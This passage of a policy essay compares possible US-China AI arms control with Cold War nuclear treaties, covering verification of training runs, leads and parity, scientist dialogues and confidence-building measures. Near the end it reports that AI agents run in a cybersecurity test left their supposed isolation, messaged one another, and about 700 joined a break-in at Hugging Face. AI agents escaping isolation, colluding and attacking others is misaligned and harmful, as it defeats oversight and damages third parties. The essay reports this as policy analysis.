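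In this respect AI resembles underground nuclear testing more than missile defense. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. They could not settle this and other differences, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. A group of scientific experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long and proposes short rounds of joint testing before governments become committed to their positions.

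Better methods could also make a threshold for training runs useless while it was still in force, a problem that a limit of 100 launchers does not have. Suppose a treaty covers runs above 100 units of computing power, and the power needed for a given result halves every year. After five years, about three units would produce a model that once took 100, and its developers would not have to declare the run.

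Violations may also need to be caught faster in AI. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years without putting the United States in much danger. But if monitors discover an illegal training run after someone has copied the finished model, they may be too late to do anything about it.

Governments can still accept imperfect verification. American intelligence was unsure for years what the Tallinn system was for, and the United States signed a treaty anyway. Daley argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable verification standards but does not settle how much doubt is acceptable. Politicians have to decide that, and opponents of an agreement can always suggest another way the other side might cheat.

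### Limits before parity

The Soviet Union accepted limits after it had caught up in ICBMs, and catching up was easier because the American force had stopped growing. American AI companies are still improving their models. If China stayed eight months behind and horizons doubled every four months, American models would always have four times the horizon of Chinese ones. China would have to improve its models faster than the United States to close the gap, and it might fall further behind if the most advanced AI speeds up research the most.

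However, a lead in AI may not last. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Chinese companies might do the same, although restrictions on advanced chips would make it harder.

Daley's argument depends on how long a lead lasts. If both governments expect any lead to be brief, each can gain from agreeing to warn the other of large training runs, because warning reduces the risk of an expensive surprise. If a lead could become a permanent monopoly, warning would help the follower and hurt the leader, who would have no reason to take part.

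Parity may therefore matter less for an agreement on warnings than for a cap on capability. The leader could keep developing its models while giving warnings, so Washington could agree to give them while still ahead. It would probably not accept a cap unless it began to doubt that it could stay ahead or to fear its own systems.

James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that even a very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or stop all of its missiles. If he is right, neither country could use a lead in AI to safely invade the other, so leaders have less reason to worry about being second. But Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that governments act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. Trump, for example, talks as though the country that wins the AI race will win everything.

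### Scientists as messengers

Soviet academicians could meet American scientists and then talk to officials at home. American and Chinese scientists have a similar forum in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent Western AI researchers, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In March 2024 participants met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

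This is more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on. It also suggests that the scientists understand each other more easily than Ruina and his Soviet colleagues did in 1964. Outsiders do not know how much the Chinese participants tell their leaders or whether anyone acts on it, but the same was true of Millionshchikov in the 1960s.

Some Chinese scientists can reach the leadership. Gao Wen, for example, lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. But Gao thinks China should not hold AI back out of general fear, so his access does not necessarily help the case for limits. Shchukin was also well connected, and in the mid-1960s he was skeptical of limits on missile defense.

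American scientists have a different problem, because private companies hold much of the best evidence. Ruina was free to share his argument against missile defense with the Soviets. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other AI developers. American scientists who cannot publish such evidence can hardly show it to Chinese colleagues. Chinese officials would then have to take the word of an American company that stood to gain if China slowed down.

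Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has said there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. A Chinese reader might take this more seriously because it comes from someone at a leading company. But Christiano was speaking for himself, and Mother Jones notes that many of the premises behind such warnings are still hotly contested.

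### What could make agreement faster

Washington and Beijing already have official talks and have announced a channel for incidents, neither of which Johnson and Kosygin had for missile defense in 1967. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, but they recommend confidence-building measures, a Cold War method of reducing risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Governments could probably agree on these sooner than on a cap.

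An accident might also make leaders more willing to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The United States and China announced their incident channel about ten weeks after the break-in. The break-in may well have encouraged the two governments, but it is hard to know how much, because Trump and Xi were also discussing trade and other matters.

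The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a serious scare can bring quick agreement. Within eight months, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline, and within ten they had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been discussing a test ban for years, and they left out underground tests because they had not solved the problem of inspection. A frightening AI incident might likewise speed up an agreement that negotiators had nearly finished, but it would not solve the problem of verification.

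Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." He thinks that before such an error happens, researchers should work out how it could start or escalate a war. That work would give governments something to agree on quickly if an accident frightened them.

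An incident could also make agreement harder if governments disagreed about what had happened. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* wrongly describes the July break-in as Hugging Face's own agents hacking their platform. That mistake is harmless in a technology article, but an equally confused account of a break-in at a Chinese power grid could lead China to end any talks on AI.
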